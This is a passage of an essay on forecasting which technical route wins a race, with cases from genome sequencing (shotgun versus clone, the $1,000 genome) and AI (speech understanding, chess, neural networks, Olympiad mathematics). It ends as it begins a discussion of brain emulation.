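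In *shotgun sequencing*, laboratories break many copies of the DNA at random, read the fragments, and use a computer to join reads whose ends match. *Coverage* is the number of bases read divided by the length of the genome. If reads fall at random, the share of the genome that they all miss at coverage *c* is e^(−c). Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, simulated how long the joined stretches, called *contigs*, would be:

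| Coverage | Share of the genome that no read includes | Average contig in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 1,500 bases |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4,800 bases |
| 6 | 0.25% | 17,700 bases |
| 8 | 0.03% | 65,800 bases |
| 10 | 0.005% | 226,000 bases |

Repeated stretches cause problems that extra coverage cannot fix. Suppose a 2,000-base stretch R occurs twice, so the true order is A, R, B, R, C. No 500-base read can span R to connect A to B. The overlapping reads show that A leads into R and that R leads into both B and C, so the computer may join A to C and lose B.

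The public Human Genome Project dealt with repeats by dividing the genome. Its laboratories cut the DNA into pieces of roughly 150,000 bases, grew each piece in bacteria as a *clone*, mapped where the clones belonged, and shotgun-sequenced them one at a time. Two copies of a repeat usually fall in different clones. In *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*, the geneticist Philip Green (1997) estimated that the complications grow roughly with the square of the number of repeats in the region being joined. If so, cutting the genome into 20,000 clones leaves each clone with one 400-millionth of the whole genome's complications and reduces the total 20,000-fold.

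Weber and Myers proposed to skip the clones and shotgun-sequence the whole genome at once. Laboratories would read both ends of fragments of roughly known length, such as 10,000 bases. If the two ends lie in contigs on opposite sides of a repeat, the computer can link those contigs even though no read crosses the repeat. A chain of contigs linked in this way, with gaps of roughly known size, is a *scaffold*.

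### The argument of 1997

Weber and Myers put the cost of the clone method at $0.30 per finished base, or about $900 million by the end of 2003. They assumed raw reads cost $0.01 per base, so tenfold coverage of the whole genome would cost $300 million. At the same yearly spending of $130 million, the reads would be ready in about three years, with $90 million left for software and computing.

In their simulation, a chromosome of 400 million bases assembled into one dominant scaffold in all 100 runs. The whole genome would have about 16,000 gaps, averaging 70 bases each. They calculated that 100 workstations could join the reads in 300 days, and faster software might cut that time nearly tenfold. They wrote that a supercomputer planned for 1998 could do it in four minutes, but by their workstation figures it would take about a day.

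Green replied in the same issue that they had not assembled any sequence, even a simulated one. They had simulated where the reads would fall and assumed that a computer would join them correctly outside the repeats. They had also spread the repeats evenly, but real repeats cluster, and some copies are tens of thousands of bases long and more than 99.9% identical. Reads from several people would also include genetic differences between them, which look like differences between copies of a repeat.

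He argued for the established method because clones "provide modularity". Laboratories could work on separate regions independently, isolate difficult stretches, and catch mistakes within one clone while there was still time to change the method. In a whole-genome shotgun, a mislabelling problem might go unnoticed for years and ruin the whole project.

Green also thought the shotgun would cost more, perhaps twice as much. The clone method used about sevenfold coverage, and raw reads accounted for up to 70% of its cost. At that share, tenfold coverage would cost 70% × 10/7, or as much as the entire clone method, before any gaps were closed. This is hard to reconcile with Weber and Myers's prices of $0.01 per raw base and $0.30 per finished base for the clone method. If reads are 70% of $0.30, a raw base costs $0.03. If a raw base costs $0.01, the clone method costs only $0.10 per finished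 base. In both cases tenfold shotgun coverage costs the same as the clone method, so the shotgun's saving depended on leaving the gaps for later.

Weber and Myers were willing to do that. They called the project's standard of less than one error in 10,000 bases, for a single copy of the genome, an "arbitrary, mythical goal". They thought most researchers wanted genes and the differences between people as early as possible. Green thought that unmapped reads were nearly useless and concluded that there was "no reason to switch". The two sides were partly forecasting different things, Weber and Myers the fastest route to a useful draft and Green the fastest route to a finished reference. The public project continued to sequence clone by clone.

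### Two drafts and a dispute

In 1998 Craig Venter's new company, Celera Genomics, set out to do what Weber and Myers had proposed, and Myers joined it. *On the sequencing of the human genome*, by Waterston, Lander and Sulston, describes two forecasts of the result. Venter expected tenfold coverage to give fewer than 5,000 contigs, containing 99.99% of the main part of the genome. The geneticist Maynard Olson expected more than 100,000 separate components, too many to place on the chromosomes.

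*The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that Celera ran 300 Sanger machines that produced 175,000 reads a day, or nearly 600 per machine. The public project had 85% of the genome in draft by May 2000. That month, *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) reported that geneticists were still debating whether the whole-genome method could handle a genome that large.

On 26 June 2000 the two teams announced their results together at the White House, and in February 2001 they published their papers in the same week. The public paper, by 20 groups, covered 94% of the genome, according to Weitzman (2001). Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reported 27 million reads from five people, collected in nine months, with 5.1-fold coverage. But Celera also used the public project's data, which anyone could download, cutting those sequences into 550-base pieces and adding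 them to its own reads.

Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in 2002 that Celera had therefore neither tested the whole-genome method nor produced an independent sequence. The pieces of public sequence that Celera used were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half its length, so the order of the public sequence could be recovered from the overlaps. Waterston and his colleagues demonstrated this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. Half of the sequence joined from evenly spaced pieces at twofold coverage lay in contigs of at least 421,000 bases, compared with 11,000 for random reads at fivefold coverage. Celera had also used the public maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes.

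Myers, Sutton and colleagues answered in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that chromosome 22 was an unrealistic test, because it is 1% of the genome and its sequence was already finished. Most of the public data were rough fragments with errors at their ends. When Myers and colleagues repeated the test with pieces that matched perfectly, half of the sequence lay in contigs of at least 2.5 million bases. When they allowed for errors and mixed in the rest of the genome, that length fell to about 20,000 bases. They credited the long-range order to Celera's paired reads. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million bases, compared with 0.27 million for the public draft.

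Their reply weakens the charge that Celera merely recovered the public sequence, but not the other charge, since they conceded that neither published assembly was a pure application of the method. Celera ran a better test in December 2001, when it reassembled its own reads with improved software and without the shredded public data, though it did use 104,000 pairs of public end reads from large clones. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, compared the result with the nearly complete public sequence of 2003. The two agreed on order and orientation for 97% of the sequence, and Celera's contigs contained 92.7% of the public sequence. About half of what was missing lay in large, nearly identical repeats, where the clone method did better, as Green had predicted.

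The 2001 paper did not show that the method worked on a human genome, but the method did work. Olson's forecast was right about Celera's first whole-genome assembly, which had 118,968 scaffolds. An assembly a year later had 4,940, and 330 of them held 99% of the sequence. Venter was right that a small number of large scaffolds would be enough, but the later assembly still had 211,493 contigs, from about half the coverage he had assumed.

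The two teams arranged a near tie in the race to a draft. The public project won the race to a finished reference in 2003, two years ahead of its target. Most later sequencing used the whole-genome method. Powledge reports in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that by December 2002 the method had produced a mouse draft better than the first human draft, and a fruit fly sequence close to the standard of one error in 10,000 bases. The mouse project still used clones to place and finish the pieces.

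### The $1,000 genome

Both drafts of the human genome came from Sanger's chemistry, which not everyone had expected. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss recalls that existing methods were clearly inadequate when scientists planned the project in the 1980s. Participants at a 1985 meeting wanted to start by automating those methods, and later grants also paid for new approaches such as mass spectrometry. The improvements that came in time to help the project were "evolutionary": dyes, automation, smaller samples and better software. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, where Schloss ran the technology programme, reported in 2004 that sequencing costs had fallen more than 100-fold in a decade (NHGRI).

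In 2004 the institute asked for a faster improvement, a 10,000-fold reduction in the cost of a genome in ten years. Anderson's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* put the cost at the time between $10 million and $50 million. The old rate, a 100-fold fall in ten years, corresponds to an improvement rate *k* of 0.46, and the new goal corresponds to 0.92. At the old rate, a genome that cost $10 million in 2004 would have cost $1,000 in 2024.

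Jay Shendure and colleagues reviewed the candidate technologies in 2004 and sorted them into five groups:

| Route | How it reads DNA | Machines that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Miniaturised Sanger | The established chemistry in tiny channels | None that took over whole genomes |
| Hybridisation | DNA sticks to matching short sequences whose positions are known | Chips that check for known variants |
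| Arrays of copied fragments | Each fragment is copied into a cluster, and a camera records all the clusters as bases are added in cycles | 454 (2005), Solexa (2006) |
| Arrays of single molecules | The same cycles without the copying | Helicos (2008) |
| Single molecules in real time | A sensor follows an enzyme copying one molecule, or one molecule passing through a tiny hole (a *nanopore*) | Pacific Biosciences (2011), Oxford Nanopore (2015) |

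The winning route was to sequence arrays of copied DNA fragments. *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome* reports that in 2008 a team published the genome of James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, after two months' work on machines from 454 Life Sciences, at a cost of less than $1 million. Solexa, which was founded on chemistry from the University of Cambridge and later became part of the American company Illumina, first planned to read single molecules. In 2004 it acquired a way to copy them into clusters, which gave a brighter signal. A forecaster who picked the right company in spring 2004 might therefore still have picked the wrong route.

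Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014, nine years and eleven months after the call for proposals. The date the goal was reached depends on whose account a forecaster accepts. *Bio and health informatics meets cloud* reports that Life Technologies made the same claim for its Ion Proton machine in January 2012. Illumina at first sold its machines only in sets of ten, for about $10 million, so few laboratories could get the $1,000 price. ADLM's *New Funding for DNA Sequencing Techniques* quotes Schloss in 2014 as saying that many challenges remained in cost and quality. In October 2016 the institute still described a true $1,000 genome as within "striking distance" (NHGRI).

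The institute had ranked routes by risk and by price goal, without naming a favourite. Schloss puts miniaturised Sanger machines at the low-risk end of its grants and nanopores near the high-risk end, and the winner was at neither end. Most researchers in the 2004 round aimed for a $100,000 genome, and the 2005 round added more aiming directly for $1,000 (NHGRI). The institute also backed the winning group early, with two of the first awards going to 454, according to Bio-IT World's *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants* (2014), but 454 lost to Illumina on price.

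By the four checks for forecasts without probabilities, the forecasters of 2004 had the winner on their list, gave a remarkably good date, and were right that the established route would not get there in time, but they did not pick the winner. The date is less impressive as a prediction than it looks, because the institute was paying people to meet it.

Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues (2020), in *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project*, credit the result to judicious funding of universities and companies, and note that the new methods were based on older ideas that nobody had fully developed. Schloss was judging a programme he had run, but Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, also wrote that strategic investments by the institute had seeded much of the progress. Bio-IT World reported that costs fell a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, which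 is a *k* of 1.7, nearly four times the rate of the decade before 2004. The size of the grants' effect is unknown because there is no record of the same decade without them.

### The repeats that both sides left out

Weber and Myers had warned in 1997 that neither method would properly join long runs of the same sequence repeated end to end, such as those near the centre of each chromosome. The finished reference of the early 2000s left these runs out. Illumina's cheap machines could not fill the gaps because their reads were shorter than Sanger's, so they suited laboratories that already had a reference to compare the reads with.

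A read resolves a repeat if it is long enough to cross it. At coverage *c*, the expected number of reads of length *L* that cross a repeat of length *R* is *c* × (*L* − *R*)/*L*, or zero if *R* is longer than *L*. At thirtyfold coverage, about 21 reads of 20,000 bases cross a 6,000-base repeat, while 150-base reads cannot cross it at any coverage.

Long-read sequencing was slow to reach the market. According to Schloss, David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea of nanopore sequencing in 1989, received a grant in 1995 and published a proof of principle in 1996. Oxford Nanopore began selling a machine in 2015. The device behind Pacific Biosciences' reads was described in a 2003 publication and went on sale in 2011.

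In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, a group of academic laboratories, published the first complete sequence of a human genome, with about 3.05 billion bases, nearly 200 million of them new. The team relied mainly on Pacific Biosciences reads of about 20,000 bases, which contain few errors, and on nanopore reads of more than 100,000, which contain more errors but cross longer repeats. The two rival technologies worked best together, as the wartime methods of enriching uranium had. The team also used cells whose two sets of chromosomes are almost identical, which removed the confusion Green had expected from differences between copies. Those cells had no Y chromosome, and the consortium completed one in 2023.

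Short reads remain the cheapest way to sequence a person's genome when a laboratory only wants to compare it with the reference. In 2022 Illumina announced machines that could sequence a genome for $200, and a newer company, Ultima Genomics, announced one that could do it for $100. Switzerland Omics' *When sequencing became infrastructure* (2026) puts the total fall in costs since the Human Genome Project at more than a million-fold, but that figure depends on the starting point. A price of $200 is a 15-million-fold fall from the project's whole budget of $3 billion, which also paid for maps, machines and finishing, and a 50,000-fold fall from the $10 million that a genome cost in 2004. Switzerland Omics regards interpretation as the new barrier, because laboratories can read a genome in a morning but doctors often cannot turn it into a reliable decision.

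### Picking the winners in advance

Improvement rates would not have settled the 1997 argument, because both methods used reads from the same machines. Computing power was doubling every 18 months, which favoured the whole-genome shotgun. Green argued that the falling price of reads favoured the other method, since a project that buys all its reads at the start pays the highest price for them. In 2004 the arrays had no record of improvement to measure. A few years later they were improving faster than any other machines, but that record would have misled anyone forecasting the complete genome, because their reads were too short to reach that goal at any price.

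The divided plan was more modular in 1997, and it delivered the finished reference. The shotgun approach had one step that nobody could divide, assembling the whole genome, but software for that step improved quickly and could be reused for every later species. In the race to a $1,000 genome, the winning design had by far the most small units, with millions of clusters on one surface sharing chemicals and a camera. The complete genome instead required fewer, longer reads.

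None of the winning routes depended on new biology. Weber and Myers correctly identified software as the missing part of shotgun sequencing, and expected to build it in several person-years. The arrays came from existing ideas. Nanopores needed the most new knowledge and took 26 years to go from idea to product, so a forecaster who ruled them out would have been right about which route would reach the $1,000 genome first, but wrong about the complete genome.

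In 1997 the public project had more backing, as well as the laboratories, the maps and a head start of years, and it did finish first. But a private company with a rejected plan matched its draft, partly because the public project gave its data away. In 2004 the institute funded so many routes that a list of its grants could not have identified the winner. Its later awards were more informative. Those of 2013 concentrated on nanopores, according to NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*, nine years before nanopore reads helped to complete the genome.

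## Early AI methods: computing power or built-in knowledge

In the genome races, software took over work that people had first organised by hand. AI researchers have argued since the 1950s about how far this can go. Some write human knowledge into a program, while others let the program search possibilities or learn from examples. Sutton's claim that search and learning win in the end rests partly on contests in speech, chess and image recognition. Those three contests and a later one in mathematics had clear results, which can be compared with people's predictions and with what the winning programs contained.

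### Understanding speech, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 a committee of scientists set a target for a five-year research programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. By 1976 a program was to understand continuous speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* puts the computing limit at about 300 million instructions per second of speech. The committee promised only "a moderate chance of success".

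The difficulty was the number of possible sentences. If 33 words could come next at each point, a seven-word sentence could take about 43 billion forms, too many for any program to compare with the sound one by one. Every team therefore used knowledge of pronunciation, grammar and the subject under discussion to narrow the search, but they organised it in different ways.

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe a program built at Carnegie-Mellon University from independent modules. One module proposed syllables, another proposed words, and others joined words into phrases or predicted what might come next. They shared their guesses on a "blackboard", and a scheduler worked on the most promising ones first. Early guesses were unreliable. The module that spotted words from sound alone found only about 75% of the words spoken. If its misses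 were independent, it would have found every word of a typical seven-word sentence only 13% of the time. Other modules had to supply the words it missed.

Harpy, from the same university, did most of this work in advance. A compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the rules for how sounds change between words into one network of 15,000 nodes, where each path was an allowed way of saying an allowed sentence. The compiler took 13 hours but had to run only once. When someone spoke, Harpy moved through the network one sound at a time and kept every path whose score was close to the best so far. It kept more paths when the sound was ambiguous and fewer when it was clear, and typically compared the sound with 3% of the nodes.

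| System | Sentences misunderstood | Millions of instructions per second of speech | Average number of words that could come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | under 10% | about 300 | not set |
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 |

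Harpy was the only system that clearly met the target, and it used less than a tenth of the computing allowed. Comparing it with HWIM and the SDC system is unfair because they accepted much freer language. Hearsay-II is a better comparison because it used the same task and grammar as Harpy. However, its official test had only 22 sentences from one speaker, so its 9% error rate amounts to two mistakes. Reddy reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II on a different set of about 100 sentences. A fifth design, from the Stanford Research Institute, never ran on real speech with a large vocabulary.

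Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, Hearsay-II, gave three probable reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. Harpy was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths, so it seldom discarded the right one. It had better rules for the sounds where words meet, which Hearsay-II could also have used. Each test run also took little computing, so Harpy's builders had tested and tuned it far more.

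Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. But the committee had predicted a date and a level of performance without saying which technical route would achieve them. Hearsay-II had been the main project at Carnegie-Mellon for three years, and Harpy first met the target in September 1976, as the programme was ending. Harpy's design came from an earlier system, Dragon, which James Baker had demonstrated in 1974. Dragon searched every path through its network and misrecognised 51% of sentences across a range of tasks, against 69% for Hearsay-II's predecessor, but it was five to ten times slower. Someone who had seen that result might have bet on Dragon's approach once there was a way to speed it up.

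Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's simple network to struggle with harder tasks that needed more kinds of knowledge, but they also mentioned that falling computing costs might make larger networks practical. The second forecast was more accurate, since the speech recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s mostly searched networks of sounds and words, as Dragon and Harpy had, with probabilities learned from recordings.

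### Chess

The goal in chess was to beat the human world champion in a match. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two routes. A program could examine every legal move to a fixed depth, or it could examine only promising moves and follow them further. Shannon favoured the selective route. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion lines of play. Even at a million lines a second, that would take more than 16 minutes.

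Strong chess players who turned to programming also favored built-in knowledge. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, spent decades on Pioneer, a program meant to reason as a master does. It solved some difficult composed positions by examining a few hundred possibilities, but it never played at a competitive level. Hans Berliner, a world champion of correspondence chess, wrote a selective program for his doctorate at Carnegie-Mellon. He also identified a serious fault in fixed-depth search, the *horizon effect*. When a program finds that it will lose a piece within its search depth, it may make pointless sacrifices that push the loss just beyond that depth, then play as if it had prevented the loss.

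The selective programs had a worse problem, similar to Hearsay-II's. A program that discards the right move at the start can't recover it by searching longer. If it keeps the right move 95% of the time, it will do so on every move of a 40-move game only 13% of the time. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their selective program to examine every move, and the new version dominated computer chess for most of the decade.

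Examining every move also takes less computation than Shannon estimated. Once a program has found one good reply to a move, it can often reject the move without checking the other replies. If the program checks the most promising moves first, this reduces the effective number of choices at each turn from about 35 to about six.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much searching deeper improved a chess program's rating by playing versions of the machine Belle against each other that differed only in how far ahead they looked. Each additional turn of depth added roughly 200 points, with smaller gains at greater depths. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76%.) Since each additional turn takes about six times as much computing, this comes to about 77 points for each doubling of speed. Matches between near-identical programs exaggerate such gains, but comparing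 machines over a longer period gives a similar figure. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and played at about 2,250 in 1983. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second in 1997 and performed at about 2,850 in its match against Garry Kasparov. That is a gain of 600 points over 10.3 doublings, or about 58 points per doubling.

Berliner changed sides before a computer beat the world champion. His machine Hitech, completed in 1985, combined hand-written knowledge of chess patterns with special chips that examined about 175,000 positions a second. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Between the matches, IBM's engineers both increased the machine's speed and added chess knowledge, so the two results can't show how much each change contributed.

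The forecasts depended heavily on what the forecasters measured. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had no trend to measure in 1957 when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. The Scottish master David Levy bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost 4–0 to Deep Blue's predecessor in 1989. In 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated about 20 years of chess programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000.

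Later programs won while examining fewer positions than Deep Blue. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary computer at about eight million positions a second. In 2018 DeepMind reported 1,000 games between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. It evaluated positions with a neural network that had learned only by playing against itself. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020. Botvinnik had been right that a program with better judgement could search much less, but the judgement came from millions of practice games rather than a master's account of how to think. Those games took a great deal of computing.

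### Neural networks against symbolic AI

Neural networks took much longer to beat their main rival, *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Both approaches aimed at intelligence in general, which is too vague a goal to test, but a narrower goal such as recognising what is in a photograph can be tested.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. One of their best-known examples is a network that should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Its output switches on when *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* is greater than a threshold *θ*, where each input *x* is 0 or 1. The output must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *θ* can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w₁* and *w₂* must each be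 greater than *θ*. But then their sum is also greater than *θ*, so no choice of weights can keep the output off when both inputs are 1.

A second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect "at least one" and another "both", and the output can subtract the second from the first. But nobody in 1969 had a good way to train the inner units. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending the approach to more layers would be sterile, and many researchers took this judgement to apply to all neural networks.

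In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called *backpropagation*. They replaced the abrupt on–off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any connection changes the output only slightly. The program can then use calculus to work backwards from the output, calculate how much each connection contributed to an error, and adjust each one a little. Others had found the same method earlier, including Paul Werbos, who described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

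Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, partly because he and Minsky thought research money was being wasted on neural networks. But he noted that more than half of the book was about what such networks could do. He was unimpressed by the new results. One network needed 2,232 training steps to learn a two-input problem, and he asked whether people should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. In a new edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert pointed out that a related four-input problem took 45,200 steps, and argued that methods of this kind usually fail as problems get larger. Papert did not expect any of the competing approaches to win outright.

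The main question was therefore how large networks would perform, and no one in 1988 could run one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reported the evidence from a five-month study that ended in February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman had asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. The answers were modest, with only four of 77 applications in regular use. The most commercially successful was probably a single artificial neuron that steadied voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. A network for classifying vowels had the same error rate as the best conventional method.

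MIT Lincoln Laboratory named hardware as the main limit. Computers of the time could simulate about ten million connections a second, while a fly's nervous system handles about a billion. The laboratory warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". It also expected new chips and optical devices to provide about a trillion connections a second within five or six years. At the rate Moravec measured, a doubling of computing power about every year, this 100,000-fold increase would have taken nearly 17 years, until about 2005. The first graphics cards with a peak speed of a trillion operations a second went on sale in 2008. The laboratory was right about the bottleneck, but extrapolating the trend would have given a much better date.

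Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored the study, wrote in its foreword that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. Popular accounts, including Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, put the recommended budget at about $400 million over eight years, while The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* gives more than $400 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), DARPA committed $33 million over 17 months and would then decide whether to continue. That is about $23 million a year, less than half the recommended rate.

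The decisive result came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five guesses. The neural network AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the best rival was wrong 26.2% of the time. The rivals used hand-designed methods to describe edges and textures, followed by a simpler kind of learning, while AlexNet learned its own descriptions from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its two graphics chips had a combined peak of about 1.6 trillion connections a second, close to the speed Lincoln Laboratory had expected to be available by the early 1990s.

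A forecaster in 1988 had little chance of knowing this, because the networks of the time were no better than their rivals and the training photographs did not yet exist. The evidence was still unclear in 2000. Neural networks read handwritten cheques well, but other learning methods matched or beat them on many small datasets. The best evidence came in 2011, when Microsoft researchers used a large neural network to cut the error rate in transcribing telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Neural networks also won a contest in reading traffic signs that year, while the best error rate in the ImageNet competition had fallen only from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. A forecaster who noticed that networks kept gaining from more data and faster chips, while progress on the established route was slowing, could have predicted the result about a year in advance.

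### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with 4½ hours each day and 42 points in total. One route to solving them with AI was to use a *formal proof system* such as Lean, in which a mathematician or program writes a proof in a precise language and a small trusted program checks every step. The other route was to train a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose for human judges to mark.

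Formal proof seemed the natural choice because a computer checker can determine with certainty whether a proof is correct. In 2019 a group of researchers, several of them connected with Lean, proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which required a program to read problems and write proofs in a formal language. The checker can also mark millions of practice attempts, just as the rules of chess determined the results of AlphaZero's practice games. But people have written far less formal mathematics than ordinary mathematics, so a program has much less to learn from. Someone must also translate each problem into the formal language first.

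In July 2024 Google DeepMind's formal systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, working entirely in ordinary language, each solved five problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Days later, the company Harmonic announced formally checked proofs of the same five problems. Its system also planned its proofs in ordinary language, so it already partly combined the two routes.

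Forecasters thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability was 2.3% among people with strong forecasting records and 8.6% among specialists. The same year, the AI risk writers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly compared forecasts, with Christiano at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. On the Brier score, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.50, these four forecasts scored 1.91, 1.67, 1.69 and at most 1.41. One event can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but all four forecasts underestimated the pace of progress.

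An earlier result had shown that models working in ordinary language were improving faster than experts expected. In 2021 forecasters hired by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best program would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the middle of 2022. A Google language model scored 50%. These problems are much easier than the Olympiad's, and they ask for an answer instead of a proof.

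None of these forecasts named a route. The Grand Challenge came closest, because its rules assumed the formal one. By late 2026 the distinction had become less useful, because a proof could be found by the ordinary-language route and checked by the formal one. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by one model, and about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error. A checker will not accept a proof with such an error, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended.

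### How much knowledge the winners contained

Sutton's account fits chess and image recognition best. In both, methods that could use more computing overtook methods that relied on human insight.

Sutton's account of the speech programme, in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods based on human knowledge, fits the following decade better than the 1976 result. The winner, Harpy, used the least computing of the four systems when it ran. It also contained a hand-written grammar and better rules about sounds than its closest rival. Reddy counted the programme among the few in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate. Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes partly automatic ways in which Harpy learned some of its knowledge, including pronunciations and sound patterns, from recordings. But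 Harpy won mainly because its builders had put their knowledge into a form that a simple search could use quickly.

Deep Blue evaluated chess positions using about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves. AlexNet's designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, so one small detector could scan the whole image. People had also labelled every photograph it learned from. The language models of 2025 had few built-in rules of mathematics, but they had learned from a vast amount of mathematics written by people.

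All four winners therefore contained human knowledge, though programmers wrote less of it by hand from one contest to the next. Built-in knowledge helped when it took little computing time and left room for search and learning to do more as computers improved. It hurt when it made a program discard possibilities early, as in the selective chess programs, or took so long to apply that the program could consider few alternatives. A forecaster could have checked for this by asking how much each program would improve on a computer ten times as fast. A chess program that relied on deep search would look further ahead, while one limited by its author's list of good moves would gain much less.

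### The winners before they won

| | Harpy, 1975 | Deep chess search, 1975 | Neural networks for images, 2010 | Mathematics in ordinary language, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement rate | No record, though Dragon had been promising | Tied to computer speed, which was rising fast | Slow on images, but fast for the chips they used | Very fast |
| Modularity | Low, with all knowledge in one network | High, since engineers could speed up the search alone | Low, since every connection was trained together | Low, while the formal rival could check each step |
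| New understanding needed | Little | Little | Little, although nobody could explain why large networks worked | Some, mainly how to train on proofs that no program could mark |
| Backing | Less than Hearsay-II | Less support from chess experts | Less than its rivals | Far more than formal proof |

The rate of improvement was the most useful guide, provided the forecaster tracked computing power as well as results on the task. In chess, the link between computer speed and playing rating was steady enough to predict when programs would reach the goal. In image recognition, the trend in chips was clear for two decades, but forecasters could not tell from it how much computing power or data would be enough.

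Choosing the most modular approach, meaning the one with the most separable parts, would mostly have meant choosing one that lost. Hearsay-II was the most modular speech system by design, and its builders could add or remove a source of knowledge without rewriting the others. Harpy's fused network was harder to extend, but each test took so few resources that its builders could run many more of them. The Wrights had the same advantage with their gliders. Neural networks have a similar advantage, because a researcher can train a larger one without redesigning its parts.

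The winning approaches needed little new understanding of the problem itself, such as how grandmasters think or how people recognise a cat. Backing was a poor predictor of success in speech and image recognition, where the better-supported approach lost. It was a good predictor in mathematics because companies had already spent billions of dollars on language models for other purposes. The US Navy had similarly paid for the light water reactor before anyone needed it to generate electricity.

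## Human-level AI: copying a brain or engineering a mind

In speech, chess, image recognition and mathematics, judges could tell when a program had reached the goal. Human-level AI is harder to define, and the race to build it is still under way. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave one of the clearer definitions: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

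One route to human-level AI is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software. The other is engineered AI, which includes today's language models and every other attempt to make a machine intelligent without copying a particular brain. Since the 1990s, several careful writers have thought emulation had a good chance of coming first.

### The case for emulation

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if designing intelligence from scratch proved to be one of the hardest design problems people face. Economic growth would still produce computers as powerful as the brain, but nobody would know how to program them to think. Neuroscientists might, however, learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses (the junctions between cells), respond to signals. Engineers could then combine models of those parts into a model of a whole brain. Hanson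 compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in.

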